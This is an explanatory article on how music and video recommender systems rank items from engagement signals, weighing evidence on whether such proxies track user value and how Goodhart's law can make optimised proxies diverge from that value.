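# Proxy objectives in recommender systems and the narrowing of what people are shown

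## How a recommender turns behaviour into a ranking

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large catalogue and ranks them for a particular person. Music services use them to choose songs, social networks to choose posts, and shops to choose goods. They exist because these catalogues are too large to browse. Spotify, the largest music streaming service, offers more than 100 million tracks, according to *Personalization in the Era of LLMs*, a talk by Verma, one of its machine-learning engineers. In May 2026 Spotify (2026) counted 761 million active users.

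A recommender should deliver user value, meaning how good an item or service is for the user, as the user would judge it on reflection. A service can't log this, but it can log plays, listening time, skips and saves (together, engagement), and check whether the user is still active or subscribed some months later (retention). Engineers therefore have the software maximise some combination of these as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal they care about. A measure tends to become less useful as a guide once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Researchers disagree about how good a substitute the proxy is, whether it remains one under heavy optimisation, and whether it narrows the range of music people hear.

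### From catalogue to list

No model can score every item for every user in the time a page takes to load, so recommenders work in stages, starting with fast, rough methods and ending with slower, more precise ones. According to Verma, candidate generation at Spotify cuts millions of items to a few hundred, and one or more rankers then produce the final list. Meta (2023) describes the same arrangement in more detail for Explore, the part of Instagram where people look for new posts. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes a ranking funnel behind Instagram's feed and short videos too, and adds that machine-learned recommendations also determine which comments surface and which notifications count as important.

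The first step is candidate selection, or retrieval. On Explore, several sources each pick hundreds of posts out of billions. One may supply posts that are popular locally, and another may supply posts similar to those the user has liked or saved. A third uses a pair of neural networks. One network turns what the company knows about the user into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for each post. Training adjusts both networks so that a user's embedding is similar to those of posts the user engaged with. The system then retrieves the posts whose embeddings are closest to the user's. This is fast because Meta can compute the posts' embeddings in advance, but it is rough because neither network can use data about the user's past interactions with a particular post or its author, which is usually the most informative data.

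Engagement thus shapes the list before any scoring formula applies, and an item that retrieval misses never gets a score. In *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify*, D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters by adding suggestions from a new podcast recommender, GLIDE, to the existing pool of candidates without changing the ranker that scores it. Over 21 days, users in the test group streamed 5.4% more from shows outside their current habits, and 14.3% more from shows they had never played, than the control group.

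Prediction follows. On Explore a light model first reduces thousands of candidates to about 100. Meta trains it on an indirect target, namely which posts the heavier model after it would place near the top. The heavier model can use the user's history with the item. For each remaining post it estimates the probability that this user will click it, like it, ask to see less of its kind, and so on. A formula then combines the probabilities into one number:

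Score = w_click × P(click) + w_like × P(like) − w_see less × P(see less) + …

Each w is a weight that the company sets. Meta calls the formula a value model and describes it as "our approximation of the value that each media brings to a user". Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a page for the general public, also says that posts the system predicts will provide more value appear higher in the feed. But the formula adds up the likelihoods of logged actions. It is an assumption that this sum tracks value in the ordinary sense, and much of the dispute about recommenders is over how safe that assumption is.

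After scoring posts, the recommender applies rules that rearrange the list. Instagram removes or demotes content that may be harmful and can keep posts by the same author from following one another. X, formerly Twitter, uses a formula in which each further post by one author counts for less and posts from accounts the user does not follow lose part of their score, according to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a third-party reading of the company's published code.

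The system logs what the user does next and uses the log as training data for the next round. This creates a feedback loop, in which past recommendations shape the behaviour that later ones depend on. Instagram can retrain its Explore models every hour. In their 2019 book chapter *Music Recommendations*, Jannach, Kamehkhosh and Bonnin note that the data is biased partly because users can only give feedback on recommendations they received. A song the system never offered looks much like a song nobody wanted. When Spotify's engineers trained GLIDE, they tried to weaken the loop by drawing examples from several parts of the app and capping the number that any one episode could contribute. They also gave extra weight to plays from randomised or exploratory placements, where the service had recommended items partly to learn about them.

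Companies also use a measure of success to choose between versions of a model. Before replacing an old version with a new one, they usually test both on live users. Zhao and Schultzberg, in *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*, describe such comparisons as a normal part of improving personalisation. The version that does better on the experiment's measure wins, so a proxy can influence the system even when it isn't in the scoring formula.

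### What each signal may mean

In music the logged actions are mostly listening events, and each has an obvious reading and several others.

A play past 30 seconds is the least demanding evidence of taste. Spotify counts a stream from that point, so the threshold has a commercial meaning, but it mainly rules out songs that the listener rejected in the opening bars. A listener can also leave a song playing because their phone is in their pocket.

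Completion is weaker evidence of enjoyment for a song than for a long article, because a song plays to its end unless someone stops it. The reader has at least kept scrolling, whereas the listener may have done nothing or even left the room. Jannach and colleagues note that people put music on for purposes such as creating an ambience for a party, getting through the washing-up and relaxing before bed. For all of these, people will finish an inoffensive track about as reliably as one they love.

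A skip does require an act, and Jannach and colleagues remark that it can count as both implicit and explicit feedback. The reason for the skip is still unclear. The listener may dislike the song, or may like it but have heard it an hour ago, find it too slow for a run, or be looking for another track on the album. Skips in quick succession are probably easier to interpret. *The art and science of recommender systems*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Spotify's research director Mounia Lalmas, describes a listener who skips the first five songs of a newly recommended playlist and closes it in frustration.

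Saving a song to a library or playlist takes a deliberate decision, so a save is better evidence of liking than a completed play. But people save a song once, so they are unlikely to save an old favourite again. A low probability of a save may therefore mean either that the user is indifferent to the song or that they like it and saved it long ago. Some saves are also bookmarks for songs that the user never plays, or additions to a playlist for someone else.

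Repeat play carries more weight in music than in film or news, because listeners often return to the same tracks. It often reflects love of a song, but it can also reflect routine, such as playing a recording of rain every night or replaying a song in the car for a three-year-old. Thebigger problem in the second example is that more than one person may use an account. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) includes shared accounts among roughly 50 stress scenarios for a Spotify system that writes descriptions of users' tastes.

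Session length is even harder to interpret. A long session could mean that the user enjoyed the music, struggled to find something to play, or left the speaker on. Scrolling within a session can also be ambiguous. Lalmas's talk treated long scrolling as a likely sign that the user wants something new, but the log would look the same if the user wanted an old favourite and could not find it.

Retention is the measure most closely tied to the company's income, and it usefully combines many experiences. For the same reason, it gives little information about any one song, and it takes months to observe. People also keep a subscription for reasons that have little to do with recommendations, such as the playlists they have built over the years, a family plan, or not getting round to cancelling.

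The signals still have some value. Errors from music played to an empty room or for a child in the car may average out over many plays, and several signals together are more informative than one. But averaging removes only errors that affect all items equally. If quiet background music plays to the end more often than demanding music for reasons unrelated to liking, more data will only reproduce that error more precisely.

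### How much each signal counts

Since the signals mean different things, the ranking depends on how they are weighed against each other. The following example is invented, but it has the structure of the formulas that companies have published. Suppose a music service scores songs by

Score = P(complete) − P(skip) + w × P(save)

and has one place left in a playlist. One candidate is a song the user knows well. The other is new to the user.

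| | P(complete) | P(skip) | P(save) | Score with w = 2 | Score with w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar song | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| New song | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

With w = 2, the familiar song scores well above the new one. Without saves, it scores 0.75 and the new song scores 0.20, a gap of 0.55. The new song's advantage in saves is 0.07, so it ranks first only if 0.07 × w exceeds 0.55, which requires w to be above about 7.9. At that weight, a save adds nearly eight times as much to the score as an equally likely completion.

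Deciding whether a save is worth eight completed plays amounts to a judgement about what is good for the listener. Better prediction cannot settle it, because the order of the two songs would depend on w even if all six probabilities were exactly right. A service meant to provide company during the working day could defend a low weight, while one meant to give people music they will still care about in ten years has reason to set it higher.

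In practice, engineers rarely choose weights by thinking through such questions. Meta describes using Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that tries out settings on live users. Engineers specify a metric to improve and limits on how far other metrics may fall. The search can take more than a month, so Meta also has a quicker method that uses past experiments to learn how changes in offline measurements translate into changes online. Both methods need a target metric from the start. If engineers choose listening time, that choice is the judgement about value, and the weights follow from it.

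The form of the equation matters as well as the weights. Instagram (2020) described a score that multiplies probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, where Explore's formula adds them:

Value = P(like)^w_like × (1 − P(not interested))^w_see less

If rejection is nearly certain, the second factor is close to zero, and so is the whole score, however likely a like may be. Multiplication also makes the ranking depend on the ratios between probabilities rather than the differences. For the two songs above, with every exponent set to 1, the familiar song gets 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.01, or about 0.008, and the new one gets 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.08, or about 0.029. The new song now ranks higher without any special weight on saves, because it is eight times as likely to be saved. In the sum, that advantage made a difference of only 0.07.

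Spotify's Investor Day material and Verma's talk contain no scoring formula, so actual numbers have to come from other sources, mainly X. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported in January that the company had released the code behind its main feed. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, and codepointer counts 18 probabilities in it, with negative weights for reactions such as blocking an author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's unofficial reading of the code, gives a like a weight of 0.5 and each predicted second spent on a post a weight of 0.004. By these weights, 125 predicted seconds add as much to the score as one certain like, although the blog cautions that the effect on a real feed depends on how the predictions are distributed.

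The weights from Twitter's earlier release were more lopsided. According to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, so one reply counted as much as 54 likes. Replies include quarrels, and rewarding strong reactions is still risky. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. Published weights also go out of date. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted of the earlier release that platforms adjust their weights often and that Twitter had already updated the file once.

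### From ratings to predicted behaviour

Early recommenders asked people for their opinions. Ringo, a music service that went online in 1994, had users rate 125 artists, some popular and some picked at random. It compared each user's ratings with other users' ratings and emailed suggestions.

Streaming gave recommenders a record of every listener's plays to learn from, whereas few listeners rate songs. Ratings can also be misleading. Jannach and colleagues mention that some users state preferences to create a public image and then mostly listen to something else. They cite evidence that play counts can yield more accurate recommendations than ratings.

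The method that Spotify used around 2014, which Jannach and colleagues reconstruct from public presentations, shows how plays took over the role of ratings. Picture a table with a row for each user and a column for each track. A cell holds 1 if the user has streamed the track at least once and 0 otherwise. The model gives each user u a vector p_u and each track i a vector q_i, and looks for the values that minimise

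Σ c_ui (r_ui − b_u − b_i − q_i · p_u)² + λ (‖q_i‖² + ‖p_u‖² + b_u² + b_i²)

Here r_ui is the 1 or 0 in the cell, b_u and b_i allow for users who play a lot and tracks that everybody plays, and the term with λ keeps the numbers small so that the model does not end up simply reproducing the table. The number of plays affects only c_ui, which gives more weight to errors on songs the user has played often. The equation has the same form as a rating predictor, but it is fitted to whether someone pressed play, and repeated plays count as a reason for greater confidence.

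Video recommendation went through a similar change. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) describes an influential 2016 YouTube model that weighted each watched video by its watch time, which assumes that interest rises linearly with minutes watched. A later method groups videos of similar length and predicts where a viewing's watch time falls within its group, so that long videos do not rank higher just because they are long. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), the YouTube system then in use scored items by their expected immediate engagement, without considering later visits.

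In 2026 Spotify described much larger models that learn from the same kind of material. At its Investor Day on 21 May, also covered in Axios' *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era* (2026), the company presented a "Large Taste Model" trained on trillions of behavioural signals from music, podcasts and audiobooks. It reported 3.4 trillion "taste signals" a day. In 2021 it had reported nearly half a trillion events a day, though the two figures may not be counts of the same thing.

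Verma's talk describes part of how Spotify's recommender works. Spotify computes an embedding every day for each of more than a billion users, including people who have not opened the app that month. It turns each catalogue item into a short series of tokens, the units in which language models process text. In GLIDE, an episode is four tokens, each with 256 possible values, and similar episodes tend to share their first tokens. A language model can then generate the next episode's tokens much as it would generate the next word. Verma said that podcast recommendations already worked this way and that the method would be used more widely. Spotify also wants to replace its product teams' separate models with a shared one. *AI Product Management at Spotify* (Lindström, Vohra and Corona, 2026) describes a product manager's job there as deciding what a shared recommendation model learns and how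 other teams can use it.

A user's taste can now be represented in text as well as in numbers. Fazelnia and colleagues use a language model to summarise a user's listening in a few paragraphs, based on artists, genres, follows, hidden items, the balance between repeat and exploratory listening, and the time of the week. Users can add a note such as "more jazz", which the system keeps separate from what it has inferred. When the researchers used these profiles to pick out a user's future tracks, the profiles alone scored 0.937 on a measure of how near the top the right track came (1 would be perfect). The behavioural embedding scored 0.956, and the two together scored 0.962. The embedding was the better single predictor, though the test somewhat favours it because the right answer was itself later behaviour.

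The business figures are similar. Spotify credited early uses of its taste model with 9% growth in songs saved from Autoplay, a 9% improvement in podcast discovery from the home page and nearly 20% more interaction with its AI disc jockey's messages. Its finance chief named engagement, revenue, efficiency and retention as the measures behind its investments. At the same event, the company said it was not "focused on maximizing engagement at any cost" and made "Time Well Spent" a theme of the day. It supported that claim with a brand study that ranked Spotify first among major platforms. The study is evidence about the service as a whole, not about whether the additional saves and interactions were good for the people who made them.

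Spotify announced one change in what it collects. It used to infer what users wanted from signals like skips and saves, and users can now tell it in words. In *Spotify will soon let you customise app's music recommendation*, Kumari reported in March that a feature called Taste Profile would let Premium users in New Zealand inspect and correct the company's profile of them.

### Exposure, familiarity and two kinds of diversity

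Claims about what recommenders do to people's listening often run together things that can move separately.

Exposure is what a user is shown, and consumption is what the user plays, watches or reads. In the GLIDE experiment, the new source supplied about 34% of the test group's recommendations, a large change in exposure, while streams outside users' habits rose by 5.4%. People ignore most of what a home page offers. Autoplay nearly closes the gap between exposure and consumption, because the next song starts unless the user intervenes. It therefore helps to separate organic listening, where the user chose the song through search, their library or their own playlist, from programmed listening, where an algorithm or an editor chose it. Narrowing, a fall in the variety of one user's exposure or consumption, may occur in only one of these kinds of listening.

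An item is familiar if this user already knows it and popular if many users play it, so a worldwide hit can be unfamiliar to someone who listens only to early music. Familiarity comes in degrees. D'Amico and colleagues call a podcast habitual if the user has played it for at least ten minutes in the past 28 days. They divide the remaining podcasts into those the user has played at some point and those the user has never played. A first play of an item or artist counts as a discovery, even if the user never returns to it.

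The same team found that one version of their model was best at identifying the episodes users had played, but it did so by recommending more popular episodes. Human raters and a language model acting as judge both preferred another version, whose choices fitted users' interests better.

Individual diversity is the variety in what one user consumes, and aggregate diversity is the variety across all users. A recommender can raise one while lowering the other. If four listeners play only jazz, metal, folk and techno respectively, and a recommender leads them all to play pop and hip-hop instead, each listener goes from one genre to two, while the group goes from four to two. If four other listeners all play the same five chart acts, and a recommender steers each of them instead to three little-known bands that none of the others hear, each listener's range shrinks from five artists to three,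 while the group's grows from five to twelve.

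## The case that engagement is a fair measure of value

On the most favourable view of engagement, a service that keeps people listening or watching is mostly giving them what they want. One argument for this view is that people's choices reveal their preferences. The other is that a company has a reason to serve its customers well if they can leave.

### What choices reveal

When a person chooses one of two things they could have had on the same terms, the choice is evidence that they value it at least as much as the other. Economists call this inference revealed preference. Shoppers reveal preferences by spending money they could have spent elsewhere. Netflix and Spotify subscribers pay nothing extra for another film or song, but they do spend time, and someone who spends an evening watching a crime series gives up whatever else they might have done with that time.

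Behaviour is also plentiful. Spotify reports collecting "taste signals" that work out to roughly 4,500 a day for each monthly user. Few users would answer even ten questions a day, and those who did would probably not be typical listeners. Behaviour is also harder to fake than a rating. A user can give a serious documentary five stars in a second, but would have to play it for ninety minutes to leave the same evidence in a viewing log. Survey answers reflect how people would like to see themselves, so where stated tastes and listening disagree, a defender of engagement would treat the listening as better evidence of what people value.

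This view requires only that the items people engage with more are, on average, the ones they value more, and that no other measure does better at the same scale. A service can then tolerate some errors, such as counting music that plays when nobody is listening.

Theory also gives reason to expect gains from acting on such evidence. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) models an item's worth to a person as depending partly on its general quality and partly on how well it fits that person. Public rankings give noisy information about quality, and personalised recommendations add noisy information about fit. Where supply is limited, as with rented flats, public rankings do not raise average welfare, because everyone competes for the same few top options. Digital content never runs out, so both kinds of information help people choose better, and the gains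 can grow with the size of the catalogue. Streaming is therefore a favourable case, provided that the recommendations are informative about fit, which the model assumes and critics of engagement dispute.

The argument from scarce time is weaker for music than for film. A film takes up the evening, whereas people play music while they work, cook or drive. Someone who streams eight hours of piano music at the office has given up little more than silence or another playlist.

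### What Netflix's recommender adds

A play is good evidence of taste only if the recommender did not cause it. Netflix personalises its home page, so a viewer may press play because of their taste, because of where the title appeared, or both. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate the two influences and estimate how much viewing the recommender generates. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

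They used the viewing records of about 2 million American users over 35 days in February and March 2025, when the catalogue had about 7,000 titles. In their model, each user on each day either watches one title or watches nothing on Netflix. The utility of title j to user i on day t is

u_ijt = A_it · B_j + β_ij + ε_ijt

B_j is a list of numbers that describes the title. The researchers learned it from what people watched, since genre and cast predict film choices poorly. A_it describes what the user currently wants, which they calculated from the user's viewing history. The term β_ij is a bonus for being recommended (a simplified notation here for several separate bonuses). Its size depends on the title and on whether it appears in the large banner, among the top 25 recommendations or among the top 100. The last term, ε, covers everything unpredictable about the day. Watching nothing has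 a utility of ε alone. If V_j is the utility without ε, a standard assumption about how ε varies gives

P(user watches j) = exp(V_j) / (1 + Σ_k exp(V_k))

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of watching nothing. Engagement is the probability that the user watches at least one title that day, so the measure counts the days on which people watch something, regardless of how many hours they watch.

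Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway, so simply comparing users who saw a recommendation with those who did not would exaggerate its effect. The researchers therefore adjusted for the information the recommender had about users and titles. They treated the remaining differences in recommendations as random, since Netflix deliberately varies what it recommends to learn from the results.

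They also checked the model against a true experiment. For five weeks, eight groups of about a million users each saw more of one category, such as films or scripted shows, and less of the rest. The researchers calculated diversion ratios, which give the share of the viewing lost by the less visible titles that went to each other title, or to not watching at all:

D(g → k) = (change in the probability of choosing k) / (total fall in the probability of choosing the titles in g)

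Here g is the set of titles that became less visible. The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the experimental ratios, which is good evidence that the model captures how people switch when Netflix rearranges the page. Rearranging the page is a much smaller change than replacing the recommender.

The researchers then simulated replacing the recommender with three substitutes. One picked titles at random. Another showed everyone the most popular titles. The third used matrix factorisation, a family of methods that Spotify used in its 2014 system and Netflix used about ten years ago.

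| Simulated replacement | Engagement | Concentration (HHI) | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, so it rises when a few titles take more of the total. A rise of 42.5% is equivalent to about 30% fewer titles sharing the audience equally. The Gini coefficient, which measures how uneven the shares are across the whole catalogue, barely moved. So in the simulation, the current recommender spreads viewing over almost as many titles as random selection would, with considerably more viewing. Both indices measure diversity across all viewers combined, so they can't show whether each person's viewing narrows.

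The 4% gain over matrix factorisation may be somewhat too high, since the researchers used a basic, untuned version of that method. But they think their estimates are probably too low, because people who got worse recommendations would come to trust them less.

The researchers also examined why people watch recommended titles by comparing a user who saw a title recommended with an average user who did not. Netflix had picked people who were already more likely to watch the title, which accounted for 51.3% of the difference in their chances of watching it. The effect that a recommendation would have on an average user accounted for 6.8%, and its additional effect on the people Netflix chose accounted for 41.9%. A recommendation roughly tripled the average user's chance of watching, but that chance was very small to begin with. Targeting helped moderately popular titles most. The biggest hits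 appeal to nearly everyone, and the most obscure titles may be too niche to target well.

These figures support the claim that the system has learned something about taste. If the effect came mainly from prominence, it would matter much less who saw the recommendation. But part of the result follows from the form of the model. Suppose a recommendation triples the odds of a play for everybody. A viewer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching goes to about 3 in 1,000, while one with a 1 in 20 chance goes to about 1 in 7. The second viewer's chance rises by far more percentage points, only because they were more likely to watch already. Zielnicki and colleagues gave each title a bonus that was the same for all users, and acknowledge that the model doesn't capture differences in how responsive individuals are. It therefore can't distinguish a viewer whom a recommendation suits from one who is easily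 swayed.

### Whether the company's interest matches the user's

The commercial argument is that a subscription service has little reason to use what it knows about its users' tastes against them. A Spotify Premium subscriber pays the same fee for one song a month as for a thousand. The company needs that person to think the service is worth renewing, and they can cancel if its recommendations waste their time. The argument is weaker for services funded by advertising, which can earn more from each additional minute whether or not it was well spent.

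Even a subscription service may prefer some items to others, for example because they cost it less. Retailers have a more direct incentive, since some products are more profitable than others. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) investigated whether this incentive leads a retailer to steer customers towards those products, and how much this harms them. They used a large randomised experiment at an online retailer, which Zielnicki and colleagues identify as Wayfair, to compare personalised product rankings with a uniform ranking based on bestsellers. Shoppers searched more and bought more with personalised rankings.

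More searching could mean that shoppers were finding interesting products or struggling to find the right one. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* therefore estimates a model of how people search and works backwards from the rankings to what the retailer was trying to maximise. It finds that the algorithm put some weight on profitability, but that personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what purchases are worth to shoppers and what they pay. The paper suggests that retailers may have an incentive to put consumers first to keep them and grow over the long term. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) report in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that the gains were uneven, so the overall increase may hide shoppers who gained little.

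Other retail studies find that the interests of sellers and consumers partly overlap. Greminger (2022) compared rankings designed to maximise revenue with one designed to maximise consumer welfare. The revenue-based rankings could also make consumers better off, and consumers lost only a limited amount relative to the ranking that was best for them. This tests the commercial argument more directly than a comparison with bestsellers, because it estimates how much consumers lose when the seller pursues its own goal. Wan, Kumar and Li (2020), in *Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers*, estimated from a field experiment that recommendations generated a surplus of $56,631, or 3.8% of sales. Two-thirds went to the retailer as additional revenue and one-third to consumers as price savings.

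*Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* describes one way the goals can differ. To maximise consumer surplus, a platform should promote "diamonds in the rough", products that are much better than shoppers expect before they look closely. In music, this might be a wonderful song with an off-putting title. A recommender trained on clicks will tend to undervalue such items, because people who expect little don't click, and the missing clicks then look like a lack of interest.

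The threat of losing customers gives a company a reason to please people who are close to leaving, but much less reason to improve the service for those who would stay anyway, perhaps because their playlists are there. It could give these subscribers merely passable recommendations for years without losing income.

### Why more engagement need not mean more welfare

Zielnicki and colleagues think higher retention should reflect greater welfare, but they do not claim that Netflix's viewers are better off by any particular amount. They point out that a recommendation can work in several ways, with different consequences for the viewer. The viewer might learn of a film they had never heard of, realize correctly that a film they had dismissed would suit them, or simply choose the film that was easiest to select. The bonus β combines all of these effects in one number.

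An invented example using the same kind of model shows why that matters. Suppose a viewer is choosing between watching a film and going to bed. The two are equally good on average, but on any given night one is better. Without a recommendation, V = 0 and the viewer watches the film on half of all nights. A recommendation with a bonus of 1 raises this to 73%.

If the bonus is a real benefit, there is a standard formula for how good the viewer's evenings are on average:

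Average utility = ln(1 + Σ_k exp(V_k)) + constant = −ln(1 − engagement) + constant

The second form follows because 1 − engagement is the probability of watching nothing, which is 1 / (1 + Σ_k exp(V_k)). On this reading, welfare rises whenever engagement does. If the recommendation only influences the choice and doesn't improve the experience of watching, the bonus must be subtracted for each night the viewer watches, a reduction of 0.73 × 1.

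| | Chance of watching | Average utility if the bonus is a real benefit | Average utility if it only sways the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Recommendation | 73% | 1.31 | 0.58 |

The viewing log is identical in both cases, but in the last column the viewer is worse off because they watched the film on some nights when bed would have been better. If the viewer had instead never heard of the film and the recommendation only mentioned it, average utility would rise from 0, with bed as the only option, to 0.69.

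Treating an increase in engagement as an increase in welfare assumes that whatever makes a person more likely to choose something also makes it better for them to the same degree. This assumption is sometimes reasonable. Zielnicki and colleagues cite an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, which found that recommendations work partly by making people aware of a film and partly by giving them information about how much they will like it. People who follow bad recommendations can also learn to ignore them.

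Viewers find out how good a film is only by watching it, so their decision to press play reflects what they expected. Uğurel and Yabe list further reasons why behaviour is an imperfect guide to welfare. People give in to temptation, settle for something adequate when they are tired of choosing, and keep up habits when better alternatives exist. Some researchers go further and model each user as having conflicting preferences. A recommender that learns from choices made out of temptation, fatigue or habit may reinforce them.

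Even someone who accepts the assumption can't convert Netflix's percentages directly into welfare. In the formula above, raising a person's engagement from 50% to 60% adds 0.22 to average utility, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.69. The same average change in engagement could therefore mean different changes in welfare, depending on whose viewing changed. The researchers also can't express the gain in money, because subscribers don't pay for individual titles.

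Donnelly and colleagues could estimate consumer surplus partly because shoppers pay prices, but they too inferred what products were worth to shoppers from what the shoppers chose. Their results are good evidence for the commercial argument because they suggest that a retailer with its own interests still served its customers better than a bestseller list would have. They give much less support to revealed preference, because the calculation already assumes it. Buying a sofa is also among the most deliberate choices consumers make. Shoppers compare sofas, pay for one and live with it for years, whereas someone hearing a song on Autoplay may have made no decision at all.

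## The case that an optimised proxy departs from its goal

A recommender searches a catalogue of millions of items for the few with the highest engagement scores. Even if people mostly value what they engage with across the whole catalogue, that relationship can be much weaker among those few, or even reversed. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

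*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways an optimised proxy can depart from its goal. Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Extremal Goodhart comes from pushing the measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the link between the measure and the goal. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people exploit the measure for their own ends. The remedies differ, and noise alone does much less damage than the other three.

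### Choosing the top score

Suppose each song has some value V to a listener, and the service sees only a proxy score

M = V + E

where E is an error unrelated to V, such as the effect of a phone left playing in a pocket. Let V and E each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average song then has a value of 0, and the correlation between score and value is about 0.71. The service recommends the highest-scoring of 1,000 songs.

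The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of M is √2, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Since V and E contribute equally to the variation in M, on average half of this score is value and half is luck. The winner's expected value is therefore about 2.3, compared with about 3.2 for the best song in the catalogue.

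| Songs to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's value | Value of the best song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The larger the catalogue, the more the score exaggerates the winner's value. But the winner also keeps getting better, and at every catalogue size the listener gets about 71% of the value that perfect knowledge would provide. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the exaggeration as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this effect doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The table supports that objection, since it shows no regularity collapsing.

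*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Here the correction is to halve every score, which gives an accurate estimate of each song's value but leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction affects the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a new song scores 3 from a few plays, with an error variance of 1, and an established song scores 2 from many plays, with an error variance of 0.25. The best estimate of each song's value is its score divided by one plus the error variance. This gives 1.5 for the new song and 1.6 for the established one, so the established song should rank first.

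The normal distribution makes enormous errors almost impossible, but listening data can contain them, since someone may play a recording of rain for eight hours every night. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 songs get an extra 10 points for reasons unrelated to their value. The winner will almost certainly be one of those ten. Its expected score is about 12.2, but its expected value is only 1.1, the same as if the service had searched ten songs instead of 1,000. The correlation between score and value across the whole catalogue falls only from 0.71 to 0.58, while the winner's expected value falls by more than half.

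Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so, change the most likely explanation of a high score. If errors are normally distributed, a score of 10 most likely combines a value of about 5 with an error of about 5, because two large deviations are much more likely than one enormous one. If errors are heavy-tailed, a single enormous error is the more likely explanation, so most of the highest-scoring songs are ordinary ones whose value has been greatly overestimated.

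El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved results about whether score and value still correlate among items above a cut-off as the cut-off rises. With normal errors, the correlation shrinks extremely slowly. With exponential errors and a value that has a fixed maximum, it reaches zero at some point, after which further selection is useless. With power-law errors, which have even heavier tails, it can become negative, so that raising the cut-off lowers the expected value of the remaining items.

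They also derived a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal justifies choosing no more narrowly than about the top half of the items. Choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By comparison, Netflix's top 25 recommendations are about 0.4% of its catalogue.

This guide shows where greater selectivity may stop helping. Even beyond that point, the chosen items are on average no worse than items picked at random, as long as the proxy's error is unrelated to value. A better song can pass any given cut-off with a less favourable error, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. A proxy can do worse than random choice only if its errors tend to raise the scores of bad items, or if its use changes what people or producers do.

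### When the relationship changes

Clicks overstate an item's value when it earns them by misleading people. A thumbnail that falsely promises a celebrity's confession attracts more clicks than an honest one, but the viewer gets less than they expected. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that if the proxy's largest errors occur among the items with the lowest value, selecting strongly on the proxy can make the expected value fall without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of value.

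Extremal Goodhart can occur even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Among people who listen for up to two hours a day, longer listening probably does go with more enjoyment. Suppose the value of t hours a day is 4t − t²/2. Over the first two hours, this is nearly a straight line. Extending that line to eight hours gives about 24, but the formula gives 0, because the value peaks at four hours and then declines. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of failure, where the fitted relationship is too simple, from one where a different process takes over. For example, many eight-hour sessions probably come from shop speakers and sleep playlists, so they are weak evidence of enjoyment. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind and often comes with little warning.

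Causal Goodhart requires a service to intervene, whereas noise and extremes cause problems even if it only selects among existing items. The simplest intervention acts directly on the measure. If long sessions were a sign that listeners wanted more music, turning on Autoplay for everyone makes sessions longer without anyone wanting more. A service can also intervene on a step between the goal and the measure. People who like a song add it to a playlist, which leads to more plays. If the service adds songs to playlists itself, the additional plays no longer indicate that people like the songs.

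A real improvement can also make a measure less useful, by removing a cause that the measure and the goal share. If a slow app makes some people listen to less music and enjoy it less, the number of plays partly reflects enjoyment. Fixing the app helps those listeners, but the remaining differences in plays then predict less well who is enjoying the music.

A recommender can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple case in which recommendations influence a user's tastes, and found that optimising the measure could work against the goal. They conclude that tests on fixed datasets are insufficient, because these can't show how people will respond once the algorithm is in use.

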